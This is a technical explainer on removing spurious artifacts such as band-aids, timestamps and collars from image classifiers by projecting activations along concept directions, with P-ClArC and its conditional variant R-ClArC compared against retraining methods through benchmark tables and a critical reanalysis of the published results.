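P-ClArC takes seconds to set up and can remove most of an artifact's effect on accuracy. It can also ruin a network, as it did in 4 of the 12 cases in the most detailed comparison of projection with retraining. Methods that retrain part of the network are usually more accurate on images with the artifact. A user can also project first and then fine-tune the model head.

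### The original experiments

The paper that introduced P-ClArC tested it on four image datasets, using filter directions and no further training. The simplest test used a small network for handwritten digits, with colour as the artifact. None, half or all of the test digits were coloured, and the results were averaged over the ten digits. The corrected network was more accurate than the uncorrected one on the coloured sets, but it still lost some accuracy as the share of coloured digits grew. The results varied a lot, perhaps because each direction came from images of a single digit and did not fit the others equally well.

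The ImageNet experiment applied the projection to a pretrained VGG-16 and tested it on 100 classes. On ordinary images, the average class scores changed by at most 0.03, on a scale where each image's largest score is 1. The artifact was simulated by adding its direction, v, to the activations. An exact projection cannot fail this test, because it removes whatever is added along v. The heatmaps are better evidence. After a projection at layer 10, for example, the network relied less on bare upper bodies to recognise "swimming trunks" and more on the trunks.

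The third network was a VGG-16 that classified skin lesions with 82% accuracy. At layer 10, adding v to every image raised the average probability of the benign class, which contained the band-aids, from 0.51 to 0.94, so v represented something that the network associated with that class. In three example images, P-ClArC reduced the relevance of the band-aid and increased that of the mole. The researchers did not measure accuracy on images with band-aids.

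An exact projection erases whatever the test adds along v, so the corrected network should give the same output with and without the addition. Its output on the altered images therefore also shows how P-ClArC affects ordinary images. For skin lesions, the average probability of the true class was 0.97 before the correction and 0.96 after a projection at layer 4, so the projection did little harm.

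The fourth network, which predicted gender from photographs of faces and relied on shirt collars, did worse. Projecting at layer 10 raised the average probability of "female" from 0.49 to 0.60, although correcting for collars should have affected only a minority of the photographs. The direction also captured uncovered ears and perhaps other features of male faces, which may explain the shift.

At layer 10, the projection corrected 8.4% of the misclassified men and 3.1% of the misclassified women, but introduced errors for 0.4% of the correctly classified men and 0.9% of the correctly classified women. The network was 94% accurate before the projection, so the percentages for new errors apply to far more people. If it had classified 940 of 1,000 women correctly, the projection would have fixed about two errors and caused about eight.

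The inventors saw P-ClArC mainly as a quick way to estimate how well a network performs without using the artifact. Later researchers used pattern directions, inserted artifacts into the test images and compared P-ClArC with other corrections.

### Projection alone against retraining

Dreyer and colleagues compared P-ClArC with A-ClArC and RR-ClArC on four datasets, using three networks for each. Three of the artifacts were artificial:

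- Bone age: extra brightness in 20% of the X-rays of one age group.
- Skin lesions: a hidden message in 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images.
- ImageNet: a timestamp on half of the "tench" pictures.

The fourth artifact, the shirt collar, occurs naturally in the CelebA photographs, and the networks used it as a sign that someone was not blond.

Every network, including the uncorrected ones, received ten more epochs of training (ten passes through the training images). For P-ClArC, this was ordinary training done before the projection was added, so the model head never adapted to the projection. The results therefore show the effect of projection alone.

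A-ClArC and RR-ClArC used the ten epochs to retrain the head, A-ClArC by adding the artifact to every training image and RR-ClArC by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ(Σᵢ mᵢgᵢ)²

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the score of class i changes along v, mᵢ is a weight for that class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all the weights were 1, an artifact that raised one class's score and lowered another's by the same amount would incur no penalty, because the two effects would cancel. Choosing each mᵢ at random as +1 or −1 for every image prevents this, because the average penalty is then λΣᵢgᵢ², whose terms cannot cancel.

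The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, followed by the accuracy on images with the artifact.

| Dataset | Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Bone age | ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Bone age | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
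| Skin lesions | VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| Skin lesions | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
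| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA | EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |
| Average | | 80.9 / 53.7 | 69.5 / 56.7 | 79.2 / 64.7 | 79.1 / 72.4 |

The results for P-ClArC fall into two distinct groups, which the averages don't show. In eight of the twelve networks, accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.1 points. Accuracy on images with the artifact rose in seven of these eight, by up to 27.6 points, and fell in the other by about one standard error. In the remaining four networks, accuracy on clean images dropped by 13 to 64.5 points, and accuracy on artifact images also fell in three of them.

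Retraining added almost nothing in the cases where P-ClArC worked best. With VGG-16, P-ClArC scored within 0.3 points of RR-ClArC on brightened X-rays and matched it on timestamped ImageNet pictures. P-ClArC also beat A-ClArC on artifact images in four cases, although A-ClArC retrains the head.

P-ClArC performed worst on EfficientNet-B0, lowering its average accuracy on artifact images from 54.7% to 43.6%, while raising the average for the other two architectures from 53.2% to 63.3%. Dreyer and colleagues do not explain this. RR-ClArC used the same kind of direction at the same layer without such a drop in accuracy, so the direction must have contained some usable information about the artifact. A likely explanation is that retraining let the head adjust, whereas P-ClArC left the head unchanged and gave it activations it could not classify correctly.

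The comparison also gave RR-ClArC more chances to succeed. Dreyer and colleagues report in their appendix that they tried 22 values of λ for RR-ClArC and kept the one that did best on validation images, but they applied P-ClArC only after the last convolutional layer. Trying a few other layers might have prevented some of the four failures, and a check on clean validation images would have revealed all of them.

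The comparison included Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), a method outside the ClArC family that penalises a network for relying on pixels inside a mask of the artifact. On images with the collar artifact, RRR was at least ten points more accurate than P-ClArC in every network. With extra brightness, the mask has to cover the whole X-ray, and RRR did not improve VGG-16 at all, whereas P-ClArC worked very well.

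Retraining has another advantage when an artifact for one class resembles a legitimate clue for another, as a timestamp does for "digital clock". Dreyer and colleagues set mᵢ to zero for every class except "tench", so that RR-ClArC suppressed the timestamp for that class alone. VGG-16 then kept its accuracy on digital clocks and similar classes, but it lost accuracy on them with P-ClArC or when RR-ClArC's penalty applied to all classes.

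### Projection followed by fine-tuning

Delzer and Bender tested a combination of the two approaches. They inserted the projection, froze the layers before it and trained the head until the average group accuracy on validation images stopped improving. The test covered the five datasets described earlier, four of which have two versions, for a total of nine settings. They trained a ResNet-18 for each setting, using 1,205 images for Follicles and 800 for each of the other eight. In those eight settings, 98% of the images in at least one class had the same artifact label. The correlation was weaker in Follicles, where about 83% of the less mature follicles were small and 80% of the more mature ones were large.

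They compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three other methods:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, on a small set with equally many images from each group.
- Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) trains the whole network further and gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher then decides whether the picture really belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, the picture joins the training data with its old label, and the final layer is retrained on the larger set.

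The table shows average group accuracy in percent. Methods that need artifact labels use the true ones. The last row shows worst group accuracy averaged over the nine settings.

| Setting | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 91.5 |
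| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 79.6 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 86.6 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |
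| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 |
| Average | 64.7 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 84.1 |
| Average worst group accuracy | 22.3 | 47.9 | 60.5 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 63.4 |

P-ClArC was the only method that raised both average and worst group accuracy in all nine settings. It improved the average by 0.9 to 27.5 points. Its gains were usually smaller than those of RR-ClArC and CFKD, but neither improved the average on asymmetric Camelyon17, and CFKD lowered the worst group accuracy there from 42.1% to 36.2%.

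Squares has only two features that matter, so Delzer and Bender could plot each network's decision boundary. After P-ClArC, the network classified many more images in the rare groups correctly and stayed as confident as before about the common ones. Group DRO also helped the rare groups, but it made the network less confident about the common ones and, in the symmetric version, gave it an irregular boundary. RR-ClArC's boundary was smoother than P-ClArC's and closer to the ideal.

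### How much the fine-tuning contributed

Delzer and Bender do not report results for projection without fine-tuning, so their figures do not show how much each step contributed. On symmetric Squares, fine-tuning probably accounted for most of the improvement. The uncorrected network classified nearly all images in the two common groups correctly and nearly all in the two rare groups incorrectly, so it must have relied almost entirely on the background. If a projection gave every image the same background value, an unchanged head would assign them all to one class. It would then classify two of the four groups correctly, for an average group accuracy of 50%. To reach 78.6%, the head had to learn to use the brightness of the small square.

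The projection makes this learning possible. The uncorrected network already classified every training image correctly, which left little error for further training to correct. Once the projection hides the background, many of those predictions become wrong, and the head can correct them only by using another feature.

Fine-tuning is less important when the artifact occurs in only one class and the network has also learned the legitimate features. In that case, Delzer and Bender explain, the trained boundary and the ideal one can classify clean images the same way. Moving every image to the clean reference value is then enough.

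### How far to trust the ranking

Bender co-authored CFKD, the method with the highest average. Unlike the other methods, CFKD used a teacher, a network trained on a version of the dataset with equally many images in every group. The teacher stood in for a human expert, who might make more mistakes, especially on tissue samples. But CFKD did not use the artifact labels that all the other methods used.

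DFR and Group DRO were tested under unusually poor conditions. DFR normally uses images the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images. In every setting except Follicles, that left eight images per group, or 32 in total, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, DFR came second. Developers normally use Group DRO to train a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already learned the artifact.

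Chance also affects the smaller differences. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with the true labels and 86.8% with almost identical labels from SpRAy. That difference is nearly twice the average gap between RR-ClArC and P-ClArC. The Follicles test set has only about 150 images, so P-ClArC's deficit of 3.2 points there could easily be due to chance. All nine networks were two-class ResNet-18s, and each dataset had one intended artifact. The test therefore does not show whether fine-tuning would have prevented the failures with EfficientNet-B0.

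### What each method costs

Computing a pattern direction took Delzer and Bender a few seconds, even without a graphics card. Fine-tuning the head after the projection took at most 25 epochs and usually finished in one or two minutes. At that speed, trying all 156 combinations of layer and other settings would take about three to five hours. Projection alone needs no training, but it adds a step for every image the network classifies.

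RR-ClArC needed more than 200 epochs in some runs, and each epoch took 10% to 100% longer than in ordinary training, depending on the layer. It also has more settings to tune, and small changes to them sometimes altered the results drastically. Dreyer and colleagues stopped after ten epochs and found that each epoch took about 20% longer for VGG-16, compared with 73% longer for RRR. For EfficientNet-B0, RRR made each epoch 750% longer on average.

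DFR usually finished within a few epochs. Group DRO often needed several hundred and sometimes more than 1,000, but the datasets were so small that even the longest run took less than two hours. CFKD required the most resources. It needs a trained image generator, and Delzer and Bender produced four altered versions of each training and validation image. With a dataset of 1,000 images, the teacher must judge 4,000 altered versions, which would be a lot of work for a human expert.

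Developers who keep finding new artifacts would have to retrain repeatedly. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a cycle of checking and correcting a medical network, and argues that full retraining is often impractical there. The paper applies the ClArC methods to all the artifacts it studies, including pacemakers in chest X-rays, insertion tubes in images of the gut and noise in one channel of a heart recording.

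### Changing the weights without retraining

A correction can also change the weights directly, without a long training run. P-ClArC can take this form. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the projection has the same effect as subtracting W v vᵀ from W and adding the constant W v vᵀz to the output. The change to W is rank-one, meaning that its effect depends only on the input's position along a single direction, v.

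Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use a rank-one change of a different form:

W′ = W + u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

k is the layer's input for an image with the artifact, and C is the sum of kkᵀ over the inputs whose outputs should stay the same. The method chooses the vector u to bring the layer's output for k as close as possible to its output for a clean version of the same image. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ reduces the effect of the change on other inputs, much as multiplying by Σ⁻¹ does in LEACE.

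This method needs a clean version of an image that contains the artifact, but Yang and colleagues report good results with only one such pair. P-ClArC needs no matched pairs, but it needs enough labelled images to estimate v and z. The results of both methods depend on the layer where they are applied. In a ResNet-18, Yang and colleagues found that the benefit varied considerably between layers and that the last convolutional layer, the usual choice for such edits, was not always the best. They therefore choose the layer by estimating how much a small change at each one would reduce the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and artifact images.

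## Projecting only when a condition is met

For each image, R-ClArC selects which artifacts, if any, to project out. Bareeva and colleagues do this because a feature can be an artifact for one class and a legitimate clue for another, and because the artifact direction is often entangled with features the classifier needs.

The striped hurdles illustrate the first reason. Even with a perfectly estimated direction, P-ClArC would still remove the stripes from the zebras. Retraining with RR-ClArC can limit the correction to one class, as it did for "tench" and the timestamps, but P-ClArC has no such setting.

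Other correction methods share this limitation. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) deals with networks that first score a set of concepts and then predict the class from those scores. An expert decides whether to keep or remove each concept for the whole task. This saves the expert time but, according to the paper, does not directly account for concepts that are spurious only for certain classes.

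### How artifact directions overlap with class directions

P-ClArC assumes that clean images do not vary along the artifact direction. To test this, Bareeva and colleagues plotted the positions of 500 random clean images and all the images with the artifact along pattern directions computed from generated pairs.

One test used a ResNet-18 that distinguishes two classes of rendered birds. The researchers had put a green box into a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled them as class 1. Clean birds varied considerably along the green box direction, and the class 1 birds lay closer to the end that represents the box. P-ClArC therefore pushed clean class 1 birds towards class 0, and some crossed the decision boundary. The clean birds in the generated pairs all belonged to class 0, so the reference value was probably typical of class 0.

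Each pair showed the same bird with and without the box, so differences between the birds in the two sets cannot explain the overlap. A more likely cause is the structure of the ResNet-18, which has only an averaging step and one linear layer after its last convolution. The box and the features of class 1 birds both raise the class 1 score through the same final weights, so they are likely to shift the activations in similar directions.

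The skin lesion network showed the same problem. Some clean images with pale skin lay far along the reflection direction. The researchers also found that the artifact directions were not at right angles to the average directions of the lesion classes.

The largest overlaps Bareeva and colleagues report are in the EfficientNet-B0 trained on ten classes of birds, where ten background objects appeared as artifacts only in class 0. They list the cosine between each object's direction and each class's average direction, and 36 of these 100 cosines are above 0.5 or below −0.5. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space would nearly always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1.

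The highest cosine, 0.90, is between one object and class 2. Projecting out that object's direction would leave only √(1 − 0.90²), or 44%, of the length of the class 2 direction. Suppressing all ten objects removes up to ten dimensions, and the averages of ten classes can differ in at most nine, so the projection could make all the class averages identical.

### Separating the directions instead

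Overlap can also come from the example images, and then better directions may make a condition unnecessary. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* computed patterns for the 40 labelled attributes of the CelebA photographs. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", had similar directions. The method adjusts all the directions together to minimise

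pattern error + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one direction, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between them. The second term is zero when all the directions are at right angles to one another, and α sets its weight.

The paper tested the result with P-ClArC on a VGG-16 that recognises blond hair. The artifact was a timestamp on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. Half of the timestamped images also had a white box, compared with 10% of the rest, so the ordinary pattern for the timestamp partly represented the box. Projecting along that pattern raised accuracy on timestamped images slightly but lowered clean accuracy a lot. With the adjusted direction, accuracy was good on both timestamped and clean images.

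This approach is less promising for the green box. If the box does shift activations towards class 1, a direction at right angles to class 1 no longer matches the shift, and projecting along it leaves part of the artifact in place. The approach also doesn't help with the stripes, because they are the same feature on hurdles and zebras.

### The condition function and the algorithm

A condition function r takes an image x and returns the set of artifacts to project out, which may be empty. R-ClArC replaces the activations a with

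h_r(a) = h(a, r(x)) if r(x) contains at least one artifact

h_r(a) = a otherwise

where h(a, r(x)) is the joint projection for the artifacts in r(x). The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the image through the whole network, and keep both the prediction and the activations a at the chosen layer.
2. Evaluate r(x). If the set is empty, return the prediction.
3. Select the directions of the artifacts in the set, and the mean activation z of the example images that contain none of them.
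4. Project a along the selected directions.
5. Run only the model head on the result, and return the new prediction.

The reference point z depends on which artifacts are in the set. Ten artifacts can form 1,023 sets, but a user can compute and store z the first time each set occurs. A set with few artifacts leaves more images for computing z.

The extra computation is small if the projection comes late in the network. For example, running VGG-16's fully connected layers a second time adds less than 1% to its multiplications. If the chosen layer is near the input, the second pass repeats almost the whole network for every image that meets the condition. When the condition depends only on a detector that takes a as input, the first run of the head is unnecessary. R-ClArC's correction varies between images, so a user cannot store it in the next layer's weights, as they can with P-ClArC.

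The algorithm evaluates the condition only once, so if the projection changes the prediction to a class with its own artifacts, a condition based on the predicted class does not account for them.

### Five possible conditions

Bareeva and colleagues propose five kinds of condition, which the table lists from the coarsest to the most specific.

| Condition | When R-ClArC projects | What it requires |
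|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | The network predicts a class associated with the artifact | A list of classes for each artifact |
| Artifact presence | A detector finds the artifact in the image | A trained detector for each artifact |
| Artifact relevance | The artifact contributed to the prediction | A heatmap or the relevance of hidden features |
| Prediction strategy | The image belongs to a cluster that someone has marked as undesirable | Clusters of activations or relevance values |
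| Expert decision | An expert decides on a correction after seeing the explanations | An expert's time for each image |

They tested only the first two and their combination, which projects out an artifact if the detector finds it and the network also predicts an associated class.

For skin lesions, the class-conditioned method suppressed band-aids and skin markers when the network predicted an ordinary mole, and skin markers and reflections when it predicted benign keratosis, a harmless growth. It left predictions of the other six classes, including melanoma, unchanged. This targets the most dangerous error, in which an artifact causes the network to classify a melanoma as harmless.

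A class condition solves the problem with the stripes as long as the network recognises the zebra, but it does little to solve the one with the green box. Clean class 1 birds meet the condition exactly when the network classifies them correctly, and the projection then pushes them towards class 0. A presence condition leaves those birds alone if the detector is right, but it would suppress stripes in a picture of a zebra beside a hurdle. The combined condition would not do so if the network predicted "zebra", but it misses an artifact whenever either part fails.

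Relevance is a more precise criterion than presence, since a band-aid may be visible without affecting the prediction. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* describes a score that could be used to test for relevance, although the paper proposes it for finding artifact images. The score measures an image's relevance values at a hidden layer, instead of its activations, along a direction computed from relevance values. Because relevance is calculated for a particular class, the score can distinguish a feature that is an artifact for one class from the same feature when it is legitimate for another.

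Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) could provide a condition based on prediction strategy. PCX groups a class's images by the hidden features that were relevant to their predictions. In a ResNet-50 trained on skin lesion images, it found a group of melanoma images whose predictions relied on a black circle that the researchers had inserted to imitate the view through a microscope. R-ClArC could project only when a new image falls into that group. Bareeva and colleagues leave conditions based on relevance and strategy to future work.

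### One direction to detect, another to suppress

The detector and the projection need different kinds of direction. In the earlier two-neuron example, the filter (1, −1) measures the artifact exactly, while an image's position along the pattern (1, 0) also includes the noise.

Suppose the artifact adds 4 and the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A detector that uses the pattern, with a threshold of 2, misses 25% of the artifact images and wrongly flags 25% of the clean ones. A detector that uses the filter makes no errors. The pattern is still better for suppression, because projecting along the filter leaves most of the artifact's shift in place.

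Bareeva and colleagues therefore keep two vectors for each artifact. They project along one, a pattern computed from generated pairs, and detect the artifact with the other, a filter consisting of the weights of a linear SVM. The two vectors can come from different layers, although they came from the same layer in these experiments. The detector doesn't have to use the classifier's activations, since the condition is defined as any yes/no classifier that takes the image as input.

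### How reliable the detectors were

The researchers trained each SVM on activations from the last convolutional layer. They used every available image with the artifact and sampled the clean examples from the rest. They capped the ratio between the two groups at five to one and gave each image in the smaller group more weight. They held out 20% of the images for testing.

On those images, the 42 detectors (14 artifacts in each of three networks) were between 88.6% and 100% accurate. These figures may overstate how well the detectors work, because if there were five clean images for every artifact image, a detector that always answered "clean" would be 83% accurate. The paper gives only overall accuracy, without separating misses from false alarms. Some of the test sets may also have been small. The three accuracies for reflections, 98.4%, 93.4% and 91.8%, would fit 60, 57 and 56 correct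 answers out of 61.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when the artifact is rare. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of artifact images and 95% of clean ones, and one image in 100 has the artifact. Among 10,000 images, it flags 95 of the 100 artifact images but also 495 clean ones, so 84% of the projections are unnecessary. Projecting only the flagged images still changes far fewer clean images than P-ClArC, which would change all 9,900.

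False alarms also add up across artifacts. VGG-16's detectors for the ten background objects were 93% accurate on average. If their errors were independent and their false-alarm and miss rates were equal, about half of the images with none of the objects would trigger at least one detector.

The detector can learn the same misleading correlation as the classifier. If band-aids appear only beside ordinary moles and the clean examples come from all classes, the detector can use features of an ordinary mole as evidence of a band-aid. It may then miss a band-aid beside a melanoma, where the correction matters most. Testing on held-out images from the same collection would not reveal this. Pasting band-aids into images of other classes and splitting these images between training and testing would address both problems. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions sometimes failed to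 trigger a correction when one was needed.

The best layer for detection varies with the artifact. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* used SVM directions to rank images by how likely they were to contain an artifact. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, the chance that a random artifact image ranked above a random clean one was 70% at the fourth convolution of a VGG-16 and 98% at the tenth. For timestamps on images of the gut, it was 97% at the fourth convolution and 98% at the last, but average precision, which is more sensitive to clean images ranked near the top, fell from 0.85 to 0.43 between those layers. A detector for timestamps would therefore do better at the earlier layer, even if the projection is applied at a later one.

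The same ranking can improve the training labels. The researchers found rulers and pacemakers in some of the highest-ranked images that had no artifact label. They propose checking the top images by eye, correcting their labels, retraining the detector, and repeating these steps until the labels stop changing.

### An example in three dimensions

The three-dimensional example that showed how joint projection can fail also shows the effect of adding a condition. Clean class 1 points are centred at (0, 8, 0), and class 2 has no artifacts. Bareeva and colleagues generated 500 points for each group and trained a network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons to tell the classes apart. They also trained a linear SVM for each artifact and applied the projections directly to the points.

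With z at the clean class 1 centre, the centre of class 2 moves as follows:

| Artifacts projected out | Centre of class 2 |
|---|---|
| None | (6, 1, 1) |
| First only | (5.8, 1, −0.7) |
| Second only | (5.4, 4.9, −3.4) |
| Both | (5.8, 8, −0.7) |

P-ClArC always projects out both artifacts, so the network misclassifies many class 2 points. With the class condition, points the network assigns to class 2 stay where they are. With the presence condition, a class 2 point moves only if a detector wrongly detects an artifact. The table shows that wrongly detecting the first artifact would do little damage, while wrongly detecting the second would move the point more than halfway to class 1 in the second coordinate.

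Both conditions preserved the network's accuracy in this example. However, the data contain no class 2 points with an artifact, which are the ones a correction is supposed to help. If the second artifact shifted class 2 points by (1, −7, 8), as it does in class 1, it would move their centre to (7, −6, 9). If the network assigned a point there to class 1, the class condition would project out both artifacts and move the point to (5.8, 8, −0.7). P-ClArC moves the clean class 2 centre to the same place, so the condition protects clean points without improving the projection itself.

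### Conditional removal in other vision models

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* summarises SpuFix, a 2023 method for image classifiers that has a condition built into its formula. SpuFix finds spurious directions for each class and replaces an image's value α along such a direction with min(α, 0). Positive values, which would support the class, become zero, and negative values stay the same. The correction is therefore specific to both the class and the image without a separate detector.

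More recent examples come from image generators, where the aim is to keep an unwanted concept out of the picture. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) changes the list of numbers e that represents the user's text prompt:

e′ = e − ρ(e_erase − e_n)

Here e_erase represents the concept, e_n is a reference point, and ρ is 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 otherwise. The method therefore acts only when the concept is present, but it subtracts a fixed vector, whereas R-ClArC adjusts the step to each image's position. To erase several concepts, the method computes one direction for the combination that is present, much as R-ClArC selects a set of directions.

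*SHIFT* (2026) replaces the yes/no decision with a gradual one. It multiplies the strength of the correction by two factors. One is the cosine between the activations and the concept direction, with negative values set to zero and large ones capped. The other comes from an SVM's confidence that the concept is still present. If either factor is close to zero, the correction almost disappears.

A similar factor in R-ClArC would avoid a sudden change at the detector's threshold, where two nearly identical images can now be treated very differently. But it would also leave part of the artifact in place whenever the detector gave an intermediate score.

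## What the experiments with conditional projection found

Bareeva and colleagues tested R-ClArC on two sets of rendered birds and on photographs of skin lesions, each with a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 and an EfficientNet-B0. It did far less damage than P-ClArC on clean images in almost every case. It is much less clear whether R-ClArC suppressed the artifacts, and in some cases the correction didn't change the network's accuracy.

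### The three tests

The first set of birds has two classes, and its artifact is the green box that makes a network predict class 1. Bareeva and colleagues trained on 5,000 birds per class and tested on 100 correctly labelled birds per class. The class condition holds when the network predicts class 1.

The second set has ten classes, and its artifacts are ten background objects. Half of the class 0 training images contain one to ten of these objects, and images of other classes contain none. Classes 0 to 3 differ only in their beaks, which makes the objects an easier cue for class 0 than the bird itself. For this set, the class condition holds when the network predicts class 0.

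The skin lesion images come from ISIC 2019, and the artifacts are band-aids, skin markers and reflections. One test set uses the original photographs, a few of which contain real artifacts, and the other is poisoned with a reflection pasted onto every image.

### Results on the rendered birds

Each cell shows accuracy on clean images, accuracy on artifact images, and artifact relevance, all in percent. "Combined" means both the class condition and the presence condition must hold.

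| Artifact and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, presence | R-ClArC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box, ResNet-18 | 98.8 / 12.1 / 28.6 | 40.1 / 100 / 17.9 | 40.1 / 100 / 18.4 | 97.6 / 97.0 / 18.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 / 18.4 |
| Green box, VGG-16 | 98.8 / 27.3 / 22.7 | 59.9 / 0.0 / 11.8 | 98.8 / 27.3 / 11.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 / 9.9 | 98.8 / 27.3 / 11.3 |
| Green box, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 / 37.0 | 91.6 / 3.0 / 24.8 | 99.4 / 6.1 / 24.9 | 99.4 / 3.0 / 24.8 | 99.4 / 6.1 / 24.9 |
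| Ten objects, ResNet-18 | 93.3 / 100 / 5.2 | 3.6 / 100 / 3.8 | 93.3 / 100 / 3.8 | 92.6 / 100 / 3.8 | 93.3 / 100 / 3.8 |
| Ten objects, VGG-16 | 91.8 / 97.0 / 5.2 | 4.6 / 100 / 4.5 | 91.8 / 97.0 / 4.4 | 87.6 / 100 / 4.4 | 91.8 / 97.0 / 4.4 |
| Ten objects, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 / 97.0 / 4.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 / 3.5 | 83.4 / 0.0 / 3.5 | 82.9 / 1.5 / 3.5 | 83.4 / 1.5 / 3.5 |

P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 90 points. When the projection was conditional, accuracy fell by at most about 4 points in 17 of the 18 cases. In the remaining case, the class condition for the green box in ResNet-18, it fell as much as with P-ClArC.

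The artifact results are much weaker. Only ResNet-18 became better at classifying birds next to a green box. VGG-16's accuracy on these birds stayed at 27.3% with the class condition and fell to 3.0% with the presence condition. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy was 6.1% before the correction and never rose.

Accuracy on artifact images can't show whether a correction worked for the ten objects, because all of these images belong to class 0, the class that the objects indicate.

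Artifact relevance fell in every row, even where predictions seem unchanged. In VGG-16, the class condition halved the relevance of the green box, from 22.7% to 11.3%, but the model did not classify any more birds correctly.

### Networks that gave every image the same answer

The checks in this part are not in the paper. They use only its published percentages and the sizes of its test sets.

For the green box, P-ClArC's results match those of a network that gives every image the same answer. All the green-box percentages fit a test set of 33 artifact images, all of class 0, and 167 clean bird images, 67 of class 0 and 100 of class 1. In ResNet-18, the results match always answering "class 0", with 67 of the clean images right (40.1%), a macro-F1 of 28.6% on clean images, and all 33 artifact images right. In VGG-16, they match always answering "class 1", with 100 of the clean images right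 (59.9%), a macro-F1 of 37.5% on clean images, and no artifact images right.

The results for the ten objects are consistent with a test set of 934 clean images and 66 with artifacts. With P-ClArC, ResNet-18 again matches a model that always answers "class 0", getting 34 clean images right and a macro-F1 of 0.7%. EfficientNet-B0 matches a model that always answers some other class, with 100 clean images right. VGG-16 gets 43 right, only nine more than it would by always answering "class 0". Including EfficientNet-B0 on the skin lesions, P-ClArC matches a constant answer in five of the nine networks. Beating P-ClArC on clean images therefore shows little about how good a condition is.

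These constant answers also explain most of the results for the class condition:

- **Green box, ResNet-18:** The network projects whenever it predicts class 1, and the projection turns the answer into class 0. Images already assigned to class 0 stay there, so every image ends up in class 0, just as with P-ClArC.
- **Green box, VGG-16:** The projection turns every answer into class 1, but the condition holds only for images that the network has already assigned to class 1. Nothing changes, and the clean accuracy of 98.8% is simply that of the uncorrected model.
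- **Ten objects, ResNet-18:** The network projects only when it predicts class 0, and the projection again gives class 0. The predictions stay the same.
- **Ten objects, EfficientNet-B0:** The network projects whenever it predicts class 0, and the projection gives another class. It can therefore never answer "class 0". Clean accuracy falls only from 86.6% to 83.4% because just 34 of the 934 clean birds belong to that class, but the network gets none of the 66 artifact images right.

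Eight of the 18 combinations of network and condition have exactly the same accuracy and F1 scores as the uncorrected model, on both clean and artifact images.

The best result for the green box came from the presence condition in ResNet-18, which raised accuracy on artifact images from 12.1% to 97.0% (from 4 to 32 of the 33 images), with only two more clean images misclassified. But the network predicts class 0 for every test image when the projection is applied, so the corrected network predicts class 0 whenever the detector finds a box. Every bird with a box in this test belongs to class 0, so the high accuracy may not show that the network recognizes these birds.

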